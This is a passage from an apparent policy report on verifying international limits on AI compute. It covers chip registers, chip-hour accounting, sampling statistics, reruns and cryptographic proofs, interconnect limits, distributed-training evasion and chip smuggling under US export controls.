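As with chips, the number of records a verifier needs to sample hardly depends on the total, so even checks that take a lot of computation are practical. Cankaya cites a zero-knowledge proof system that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were falsely recorded.

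Cankaya assumes 17 billion requests a day, so even that small share means nearly 5 million of them could still be false. His figures also don't extend directly to the largest models. He expects each proof to be ten times as expensive for a model 100 times the size, and nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact imitation of a chip's rounding.

Other researchers are trying to make proofs require less computation or be more convenient. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a record of every intermediate step in a calculation, and the verifier checks selected parts of the record. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial AI services in which the operator generates proofs in the background so customers don't have to wait for them.

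For a flow ledger, how the verifier draws the sample matters as much as its size. The imaginary operator could hide its 8.76 million chip-hours behind one false record of a long training run, among billions of true records of short requests. A random sample of records would almost certainly miss it. The verifier should pick a random chip and a random moment, and ask which record accounts for what the chip was doing then. A record that covers 1 per cent of the fleet's time would have a 1 per cent chance of being selected in each draw, and 300 draws would include it 95 per cent of the time. Shavit's random snapshots work this way.

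### Why a record is weaker evidence than a chip

Checking a record is harder than checking for a chip, because an operator can't produce a missing chip but can try to invent a convincing record of work that never happened. The figures in the table assume that the verifier detects every false record it checks. If a check exposed only one false record in ten, 300 checks would detect a 1 per cent false share 26 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. Exact reruns of inference should expose far more than one false record in ten, but nobody knows the rate for training transcripts, because it depends on how good the fakes are.

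Honest records can also fail a check. If a technical fault stopped one true record in a thousand from matching on a rerun, 3,000 checks of an honest operator would produce at least one mismatch 95 per cent of the time. The same number of checks would catch an operator who falsified one record in a thousand equally often. The verifier couldn't tell the two apart without investigating, and a cheat could blame a malfunction. Faults therefore have to be much rarer than the cheating. The target in *FlashProve-Next* is for an honest service to fail at most once in about a million responses, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm in 3,000 checks to 0.3 per cent.

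Cankaya adds that the two sides should test the system beforehand to find out which faults are normal, and agree on how an investigation would proceed. Missing chips need investigating too, but in that case the verifier knows exactly which chip the operator has to present.

The most serious difference is that hidden work may have no record. A chip register lists the chips that should exist, so a verifier can tell when one is missing, but no such list exists for jobs. A verifier who samples only from the operator's manifest will never pick a job the operator left out. The verifier has to sample from a source the operator doesn't control, such as hashes from a tap or snapshots from a chip.

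The taps solve this only for work whose results leave the cluster. An operator could still run hidden work for hours and keep the results inside, or send out only a very short summary. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't prevent all leakage, and call for separate checks on how much computing the cluster did. A verifier could use reruns to estimate how much computing the declared work took, and compare that with the chips' capacity. In June 2026, Cankaya was still waiting for other researchers to publish their work on this. Until then, traffic records can confirm declared jobs and limit what gets out, but they don't account for every chip-hour.

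### How much of this exists

Rerunning inference is the most developed check, because Cankaya has tested it on real chips with models that people use. His program that imitates chips is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed, and his experiments didn't cover training. Shavit described snapshot firmware and transcript checks but didn't build them.

Nobody had built the traffic device when Cankaya and colleagues described it in April 2026. They had simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. They expect the gap to be manageable, because other researchers have used a reprogrammed network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic at the higher speed, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. A demonstration device would need a small team of engineers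 for a few months.

Memory wipes have had a first trial, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The limit on unexplained information is still a design, with a prototype planned. The complete system in Cankaya's overview is also a design, which he published partly so that experts could point out its flaws.

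Tests against people trying to cheat are especially scarce. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. The company's targets include detecting when someone moves a chip without permission and when network traffic exceeds an approved level.

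## The case for keeping both ledgers, and for keeping only one

A verifier can already count chips fairly well, but most methods of accounting for chip-time are still prototypes. A verifier might therefore concentrate on the stock ledger and accept a rough flow ledger, or none. Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement restricts and how an operator would respond.

### Detection at the weaker ledger

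Suppose the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching the imaginary operator if the operator removes 1,000 chips for a year, but only a 30 per cent chance if the operator leaves the same number of chip-hours unreported. An operator who knows this will underreport chip-hours rather than remove chips, so the overall chance of detection is about 30 per cent. Counting chips better, so that the 95 per cent rises to 99, would not improve that, but raising the 30 per cent to 50 would bring the overall chance to 50. Baker and colleagues make this argument about their four subgoals, and judge a verification scheme by its weakest one.

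The difference in the chance of detection matters for deterrence. In Cankaya's overview, the threat of punishment deters cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The penalty therefore has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, but more than three times as large if it is 30 per cent.

Baker and colleagues attach two conditions to the argument. The first is that the operator has no other reason to prefer the riskier route, such as a large difference in cost. An operator that diverts chips has to find a secret site with enough power. Diverting chip-time requires no new building, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguising the work can slow it considerably. An operator in a hurry might therefore accept a higher risk of detection to run its chips at full speed. The second condition is that the operator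 doesn't combine small violations of both kinds.

The operator also has to know which ledger is weaker. If it chose between them at random, the average chance of detection would be 62.5 per cent. But a capable state could build copies of the verifier's equipment and practise on them, so relying on the operator's ignorance would be unwise.

Some methods, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, help with both ledgers. If a whistleblower would independently expose each kind of diversion half the time, detection would rise from 95 to 97.5 per cent for chips and from 30 to 65 per cent for chip-time. The odds are unlikely to be equal, though. According to Baker and colleagues' list of potential witnesses, construction workers, suppliers and purchasing staff might all know about a secret cluster. Fewer kinds of employee would know about an unreported run in a declared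 data centre.

### Which ledger is weaker

The flow ledger is weaker in this example, but not always. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: supervising monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the third task to become unworkable first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

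Their reason is that small sites look like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Sales records leave gaps too. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, ten times the size of the imaginary fleet.

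By contrast, they think a verifier could supervise monitored chips even under a low limit, because it can check each chip individually and, in the worst case, insist on cutting the power. The flow side would be weaker than this suggests in ordinary use, because if governments want the chips to keep working, the verifier has to rely on the imperfect methods for accounting for chip-time. The flow ledger is therefore likely to be the weaker one when chips are running and violations need large clusters, and the stock ledger when a small cluster is enough for a violation or the declared chips are switched off.

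### Splitting the diversion

An operator could also cheat a little on each ledger. Suppose each ledger raises an alarm at 1,000 chip-years (a chip-year is 8,760 chip-hours). The operator removes 600 chips for a year and leaves 0.6 per cent of the remaining 99,400 chips' hours unreported, which adds another 596 chip-years. It gains about 1,200 chip-years without setting off either alarm. At 40 per cent utilisation, that yields about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to exceed a limit of 10^25.

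The hidden chips and the unreported hours count in full only if the operator can use both for the same project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which an evader adds older, unregistered chips to a run on registered ones and pushes the run over a limit without the regulator noticing. Newer training methods make it easier to mix hardware like this. The paper also notes that distributed training is less efficient, so the operator would need more chips in total. But the operator could also avoid combining the two in one training run, by training on the hidden chips and using the unreported hours to generate training data.

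The simplest remedy is to lower both thresholds. Baker and colleagues suggest halving them, so that an operator who stays just below 500 chip-years on each ledger gets less than 1,000 in total. But lower thresholds produce more false alarms.

The verifier could instead add the two gaps together in a joint test. It would convert missing chips into chip-hours by assuming they have been working since the last check that found them, then add the unexplained hours of the chips that remain. The table compares the options, assuming that each ledger's estimate has a standard deviation of 200 chip-years and that the two errors are unrelated.

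| Alarm rule | False alarm with an honest operator | Detection of 1,200 chip-years taken from one ledger | Detection of 600 chip-years taken from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either gap exceeds 1,000 | Almost 0% | 84% | 5% |
| Either gap exceeds 500 | 1.2% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| The two gaps total more than 635 | 1.2% | 98% | 98% |

With separate alarms at 1,000, splitting the diversion cuts the chance of detection from 84 to 5 per cent. Halving the thresholds largely fixes this. The joint test does slightly better against an even split, and the operator gains nothing by changing the mix. But the errors may be related. If they always rose and fell together, an honest operator would fail the joint test 5.6 per cent of the time instead of 1.2.

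A good stock ledger wouldn't need a tolerance of 1,000 chips. With 300 random serial-number checks, inspectors would find at least one of 600 missing chips 84 per cent of the time. An operator facing those checks would do better to take only chip-time. Taking some of each helps the operator mainly when the verifier tolerates small gaps in both ledgers, for example to allow for repairs.

The verifier can also respond to small gaps without treating them as violations. Baker and colleagues propose first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, opening a focused investigation. A few missing chips could therefore prompt a closer look at the operator's chip-time. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter operators from committing a large violation through several ambiguous steps.

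An operator could also split a diversion among companies. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cloud customer could spread its work over several providers so that each sees only part of it. They think providers would probably need a way to share information about customers' use. A joint test has the same problem. If ten companies each divert 120 chip-years for one project, the verifier has to add up their gaps to see the full 1,200, and it may not know they are working together.

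### How the ledgers depend on each other

The flow ledger covers only registered chips, so it can't reveal an unregistered chip or a false write-off. The verifier therefore can't combine the two ledgers' detection probabilities as if they were independent. If they were independent, and the ledgers had a 95 and a 30 per cent chance of exposing the same diversion, both would miss it only 3.5 per cent of the time. But when a false write-off gets past the stock ledger, the flow ledger doesn't raise the chance of detecting it.

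Cankaya acknowledged this dependence when he published his design for checking records of chip use. A reader objected that the system needs, at minimum, chip tracking that both sides trust, because a government could collude with its own companies to build data centres unknown to the verifier. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem that comes before his own, but left it out of scope because he thought the solutions were more political than technical.

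Another reader argued that a strict flow ledger could make the stock problem worse. If monitoring makes chips slow and expensive to use, operators have a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips. The reader thought that making work reproducible enough to check would require rebuilding much of the software. Cankaya replied that inference is usually reproducible already. The reader accepted this but still expected training to be much harder to reproduce. If so, operators who train models would have the strongest reason to hide chips.

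Rules about inference need an especially complete chip count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines whether monitoring chips could reveal forbidden inference under an agreement that restricts AI research as well as training. It concludes that, because inference can run on relatively few chips, monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A few hundred chips missing from the register could be enough to break a rule about inference, though they might not matter much for a limit on huge training runs.

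The flow ledger can also strengthen the stock ledger. A replica with a copied serial number might pass a visual inspection, but it can't do any work, so the operator would have to report it as idle or credit it with work done by other chips. If the verifier required chips reported as idle to answer memory challenges, a replica would fail.

Most proposals include some form of both ledgers, though the form is not always strong. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how operators use their compute. Only three include rerunning declared work to check it.

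### Rules that need only one ledger

One ledger is enough if the rule is narrow enough. A cap on how many chips an operator may own, for example, needs only the stock ledger, but it limits the size of a training run only indirectly. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the computing power a customer has available at a given moment from the total computation it has done over a period. The first is relevant to a cap on capacity and the second to a limit on training runs. An operator capped at 10,000 H100s could still reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. With 16 H100s, the same run would take about 50 years. An ownership cap can therefore replace a limit on training runs only if it is very low and also stops the operator from renting other people's chips.

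A rule that requires an operator to do something needs even less accounting. Suppose a company has promised to serve customers with a particular model, and the verifier suspects it of substituting a cheaper one. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier only has to check that the declared work happened as described. It can rerun some of the requests without knowing how many chips the company owns or what the other chips are doing.

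The wording of the rule can change which ledgers the verifier needs. Baker and colleagues also consider an agreement to share access to a developer's best model. Checking that customers receive the declared model is still straightforward, but the verifier also has to establish that the developer isn't keeping a better one to itself. The developer could have trained that model on hidden chips or in unreported hours, so the verifier needs both ledgers.

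If a rule restricts only AI development, the verifier can keep a coarser flow ledger. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much compute goes to development and how much to everything else, then examining only the development in detail. The verifier would still need to look for undeclared chips, but it wouldn't have to check every chatbot answer.

### Locks in place of a complete count

Governments could also remove the need for a detailed flow ledger by switching chips off, which is the draft agreement's fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable fallback, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

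A lock built into each chip could, in principle, reduce the need for the stock ledger. Baker and colleagues describe chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they receive a licence at regular intervals. The verifier would issue the licence after checking a signed record of what the chip had done. An operator could still hide such a chip in a secret data centre, but couldn't use it to break the rules for long.

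A lock replaces only part of the stock ledger, because someone would first have to ensure that factories installed the locks and then track down older chips without them. The lock also has to withstand a state that can take the chip apart. Baker and colleagues estimate that if existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Licensing also gives whoever issues the licences the power to disable another country's chips. A milder version would let the operator issue the licences from a few of its own chips, while the verifier monitored all communication with those chips. The verifier could then see which chips had received licences but couldn't withhold a licence from any of them.

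### Limits on interconnection

For some rules, limiting the connections between chips could replace metering their time. When many copies of a model train together, they must combine their results at every step, which requires a very fast network. During inference, each copy answers its own requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed dividing chips into "fixed sets", with fast connections inside each set and no easy way to connect one set to another.

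*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the communication needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Training would require each group of chips to exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second with the others. Inference on a group of 72 chips would require about 1.4 megabytes a second, tens of thousands of times less.

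They then tested the idea on two connected servers, each with two A100 chips. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the servers, while generating text produced about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so the verifier would have to allow for occasional bursts.

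Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately for long periods. Their servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

A cap that physically slows the traffic would be a weaker barrier to DiLoCo than to ordinary training. At 1 megabyte a second, ordinary training's 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to transfer, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run lasted roughly an hour and a half without a cap. The cap would therefore make the DiLoCo run about 20 times slower, which is a serious but not absolute obstacle. Methods that communicate even less could reduce the delay.

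The limit also doesn't stop training inside a set. At 40 per cent utilisation, 72 H100s would need about 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so fixed sets of this size could work well for a training cap of 10^25 FLOP. They would reach 10^24 in 13 months, so a lower cap would require smaller sets. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists mostly of inference and might fit within the limit, but they didn't test this.

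The main attraction is that the verifier has much less to measure. It doesn't need to know the operator's utilisation or read its data, and a hardware limiter stays in place for inspectors to examine. Engineers could install a basic software version in only a few person-weeks, but it would run on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. Amodo Design has built a prototype that enforces the limit with separate network processors.

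Even a secure interconnection limiter works only on the chips that have one, so the verifier still needs a stock ledger. The limiter also doesn't show which model is being used for inference or whether that use is permitted. Interconnection limits are therefore a promising substitute for a detailed flow ledger when the rule bans large training runs, but not when it restricts how operators use finished models.

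### Confidentiality and cost

Some governments might reject a flow ledger even if it worked, because records of use are more sensitive than records of ownership. Cryptographic methods can hide the contents of the records, but patterns in them may still be revealing. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might infer from the same data years later, with better AI.

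The stock ledger also carries a security risk. Daley thinks that chip inventories, combined with other monitoring data, could help a rival learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites support national security. Keeping both ledgers makes compliance easier to establish but gives a rival more information to combine, and Daley sees no way to remove this conflict completely. If a state restricts access for fear of spying, the other side has more doubts and may demand even more access. Daley proposes that the two sides jointly test in advance what the monitoring can detect and what it leaks.

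The flow ledger would also take longer to build. Ansari considers a chip registry feasible in the near term, and says governments can already analyse trade data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect this to require special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that can check sensitive records without revealing them. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, detecting a violation twice as fast would about double the running costs.

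These obstacles are a reason to consider narrower rules as well as better monitoring. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Governments that won't accept a flow ledger could similarly agree on an ownership cap first, although a cap would give them no direct control over how operators use their permitted chips.

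The table shows what the verifier would need for each type of rule.

| Rule | Diversion or deception to detect | Main tools | Ledger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of chips an operator owns | Chip diversion and unregistered purchases | Production and sales records, serial-number checks, searches for hidden sites | Stock |
| Requirement to do particular work, such as serving a named model | False records of that work | Reruns or cryptographic proofs | Neither in full; only records of that work |
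| Requirement to keep chips switched off | Chip diversion and secretly switching chips on | Chip counts, seals, power meters | Stock, plus a check that the chips are off |
| Ban on large training runs, with inference unrestricted | Chip diversion and hidden training on declared chips | Chip counts, plus interconnection limits or workload classification | Stock, plus a coarse flow ledger or secure interconnection limits |
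| Limit on the size of training runs, with smaller runs allowed | Chip diversion, chip-time diversion and a split between them | Chip counts, compute accounting, training transcripts, a joint test | Both |
| Restrictions on how operators use finished models | Small hidden clusters and false or missing records of use | A nearly complete chip count, traffic records, reruns | Both |

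## How fast diverted chips and diverted hours become useful

A verifier that keeps both ledgers must decide how often to check each one. Nuclear inspectors base that decision on conversion time. For compute, the biggest part of the conversion time is probably the hidden training run itself, so the verifier needs to know how long a run would take on diverted chips and how long it would take using diverted hours.

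### One target at different speeds

Suppose the imaginary operator wants to train a model using 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 8.76 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4.

| What the operator diverts | Chip-hours gained per day | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
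| 1,000 missing chips | 24,000 | 365 days |
| 10% of the fleet's hours | 240,000 | 36.5 days |
| All of the fleet's hours | 2.4 million | 3.65 days |

The speed depends on how many chips are working, whether the chips themselves are missing or only their hours are unreported. Ten thousand missing chips would also finish in 36.5 days, but they would need a secret site with about 12 megawatts of power. The declared fleet already has buildings, power and staff, so diverting its chip-time is faster in practice.

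The figure of 3.65 days is optimistic for the operator because all its customers would lose service and large runs often break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have about two failures an hour. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole run.

Missing chips take longer to become useful than diverted hours but yield more compute in the end. They could complete a second run of the same size in the second year and a third in the third year, whereas diverted hours stop when monitoring improves. An inspector who finds unreported work on a declared chip knows where the chip is and can have it switched off, while a missing chip keeps running until somebody finds it.

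Detecting either kind of diversion is much less useful once the training run is over. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it could be infeasible to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. The weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte.

### How often to close each ledger

To stop a hidden training run, the verifier has to close the flow ledger, notice the gap and act before the run ends. The run can start at any point in an accounting period. If each period is a third as long as the run, the first full period within the run ends by the time the run is two-thirds complete. The verifier then has at least the last third of the run to ask questions and stop the chips.

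The error that the verifier can tolerate depends on the share of the hours that the operator takes. The 3.29-standard-deviation rule from nuclear accounting gives these limits:

| Share of the fleet's hours diverted | Length of the run | Close the flow ledger every | Largest tolerable error (one standard deviation, as a share of available hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.65 days | 29 hours | 30% |
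| 10% | 36.5 days | 12 days | 3% |
| 1% | 365 days | 4 months | 0.3% |

The verifier therefore needs a crude check about once a day and a very accurate one a few times a year. The daily check could use a higher alarm threshold, because a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would cause about 15 false alarms a year. A takeover of the whole fleet would still be obvious, and a power meter for the building might be enough to detect it. The accurate check is harder because no current method of adding up declared work comes close to an error of 0.3 per cent. Random samples of records or memory snapshots are more promising for detecting slow diversions.

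The stock ledger can usually be checked less often than the flow ledger, because missing chips will still be missing at the next count. If 1,000 chips disappear, a count every six months leaves at least six months to find them before they reach the target. If 10,000 disappear, the counts have to be about 18 days apart to leave the same share of the run for finding them. The draft agreement's 90-day updates would come too late if more than about 4,000 chips vanished just after an update.

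All these intervals depend on the target. Under the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, each would be about 12.6 times shorter.

In Shavit's example, inspectors examine 63 chips every 30 days. If 1,000 declared chips worked full-time on a hidden run, each monthly inspection would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding evidence at his snapshot rate. The cumulative chance would pass 90 per cent after four months, with eight months of the run left. Inspectors would almost certainly find evidence of a run on 10,000 chips within a month, but they might have less than a week to stop it.

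The 30-day window is too long to stop a run on the whole fleet. About 31 per cent of the chips would take a snapshot during the run's 3.65 days, so 63 inspections would almost certainly find one. But the inspectors might arrive 26 days after the training had finished, when they could prove the violation but not prevent it. To prevent it, the verifier would also need the crude daily check.

### Getting a model out of a monitored site

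Declared clusters have the faster connections. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, roughly a thousand times as much as typical internet links. A hidden run there could therefore use ordinary training methods, but the operator would then have difficulty using the model somewhere the verifier isn't watching.

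A limit on outgoing traffic could delay this. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, over three times as long as the whole fleet would take to train it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its models from theft.

A simple limit on traffic works poorly for a large fleet that serves customers, though. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips need 1.4 megabytes a second. At the same rate per chip, the imaginary fleet would need about 1.9 gigabytes a second for its questions and answers, which is enough to send the model out in under nine minutes. The verifier would therefore also have to rerun some of the declared work, to limit how much data could be hidden in the traffic.

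The operator could also leave the model in the declared data centre and use it there, but this would take more unreported chip-time and give the verifier more chances to notice.

Missing chips are most useful for running a model that has already been trained. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. A hidden stock of chips that would need years to train a model could therefore run one as soon as the model arrived. If the verifier fails to stop the training, even a small gap in the stock ledger becomes serious.

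### Training across distant sites

A thousand missing chips in one building could have connections as fast as those in a declared cluster. Their connections would be slower only if the operator scattered the chips among small sites to make them harder to find.

Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that ordinary training, in which sites exchange results after every step, would take about 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters over typical home connections. DiLoCo, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to test their traffic limit, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for up to several hundred steps. The sites then combine their changes, update the shared model and start again from the result.

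The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend suggests 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster, but nobody has trained a model on close to that many.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two groups that use these methods: large companies linking their own data centres, and communities pooling computers over the internet. The companies have much better connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same distances. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged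 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for models trained the ordinary way.

Google's method also lets the other sites continue when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Training them as one group kept 40 per cent of their capacity doing useful work, and dividing them into 16 groups raised this to 86 per cent. Such methods could therefore also remove much of the delay that hardware failures cause for an operator that diverts a whole declared fleet.

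Training runs over the public internet are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and was the largest of its kind as of March 2026. The imaginary operator's target is 26 times that amount.

Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards. Per unit of computing power, the network processed tokens at 63 per cent of the rate of a centralised H100 cluster. That is impressive given how often machines dropped out, but the run was small. The usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token puts its sustained speed at that of about 22 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

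In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. Epoch AI thought larger runs were technically feasible but doubted that volunteer networks could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. This doubt is less reassuring for a verifier, because an operator that has diverted 1,000 H100s already has chips and doesn't need to gather them from volunteers.

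### The memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI published the first results of a simulation of this kind of cheating. Its researcher Robi Rahman tested whether an evader could train a large model across many sites, each below the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s. The full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May, concludes that this is feasible. At an internet speed of 100 megabits a second, reaching 10^25 FLOP across such sites would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. If chip-hours rise in proportion to cost, 1,000 scattered chips would need about three years instead of one to reach the imaginary operator's target.

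The draft already banned such networks, but its threshold for registering a site was based only on computing speed. Memory matters too, because in the simplest kind of distributed training each site must hold a full copy of the model. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the threshold and still hold a large model.

MIRI therefore added a memory limit. A cluster must now be registered if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. An evader who stays below the memory limit has to either train a smaller model, which makes poor use of a large amount of compute, or split the model across several sites, which adds delays and errors.

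MIRI's April summary claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The May study also estimates about five times as many sites, but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure suits the imaginary operator better because it applies to a run of nearly the same size. It would lengthen the three-year run to about four and a half years.

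The number of sites may matter more than the cost, because each site needs equipment, electricity and technicians, any of which could expose the network. According to the May study, whistleblower programmes would probably work well against companies but poorly against states, the memory limit would be moderately effective against both, and monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to work well. The study also recommends coordinated inspections of suspected sites, because training that uses newer methods can continue after some sites are lost. The burden on honest users should be small, as ordinary research workstations and single AI servers fall well below the memory limit.

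These results come from a simulator whose main efficiency estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The study extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Results from *Covenant-72B*, a partial check, were better than several of the simulator's assumptions. The study describes its general conclusion as robust but its exact figures as very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. It also assumes that the evader has enough training data and is willing to keep the operation secret for up to two years.

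The memory limit is much less useful against hidden inference. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a one-terabyte model, so an operator could run one of the top open models without reaching the threshold. Barnett expects governments would have to monitor even small clusters if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

### A shrinking target

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, the imaginary operator would soon need fewer than its 1,000 chips. The table shows how many missing H100s it would take to match the target model with a year of training. Its slowest rate is the May study's assumption for a world where an agreement restricts AI research.

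| Yearly improvement in algorithms | H100s needed after one year of progress | After two years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 667 | 444 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 333 | 111 | Just under 4 years |
| 60-fold | 17 | Fewer than 1 | 1 year |

As fewer chips were needed to train a given model, inspectors would have to count chips more precisely and check the flow ledger more often. If training became three times as efficient each year, the whole fleet could train an equivalent model in about 29 hours after one year and 10 hours after two. A verifier could keep up for a while by lowering the limit on training runs, but Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

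Better algorithms also weaken countermeasures that only increase the compute needed to cheat. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would cancel out the memory limit's extra 50 per cent in about four and a half months. At 1.5-fold, this would take a year. The draft agreement's restrictions on AI research are therefore important for keeping its chip limits useful.

Chips also improve, by about 1.37-fold a year in computing power per dollar. This makes each newly diverted chip more valuable, though it doesn't speed up chips that are already missing. The verifier should convert both ledgers into H100-equivalents, because counting an hour on a new chip as an hour on an H100 would understate what the operator could do with it.

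Slower progress has a drawback for the verifier, because it gives operators a reason to attempt longer runs. The May study uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If a run lasts longer than this limit, a developer who started later with better technology and more money would overtake it. At current growth rates the limit is about four and a half months, so a year-long run on 1,000 missing chips would usually be a poor choice. Under the slower growth that the study assumes for an agreement, the limit rises to 740 days. A small hidden stock could then be worth using for two years, so an accurate chip count would matter more under a strict agreement than it does today.

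## What US export controls show about missing chips and rented chip-time

No agreement with a stock or flow ledger has ever been in force, so nobody knows how often operators would cheat on one. The best field evidence comes from US export controls, which since October 2022 have required licences to export the most advanced US AI chips to China. Smugglers have had strong reasons to evade these controls.

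US export controls don't require buyers to register the chips they hold or give international inspectors a right to see them. China never agreed to the controls, and selling smuggled chips isn't illegal there. A treaty verifier with a register and a right to inspect should therefore find missing chips more easily than US officials have. But most of the known smugglers were middlemen working for profit, and a state that broke a treaty could spend far more on hiding its chips.

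The controls also restricted where chips could go much more than who could use them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent time on one abroad.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and more than six times the imaginary fleet.

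Epoch AI combined two methods. One, the diversion method, starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that appear in indictments and press reports. It discounts that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumes this share is about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

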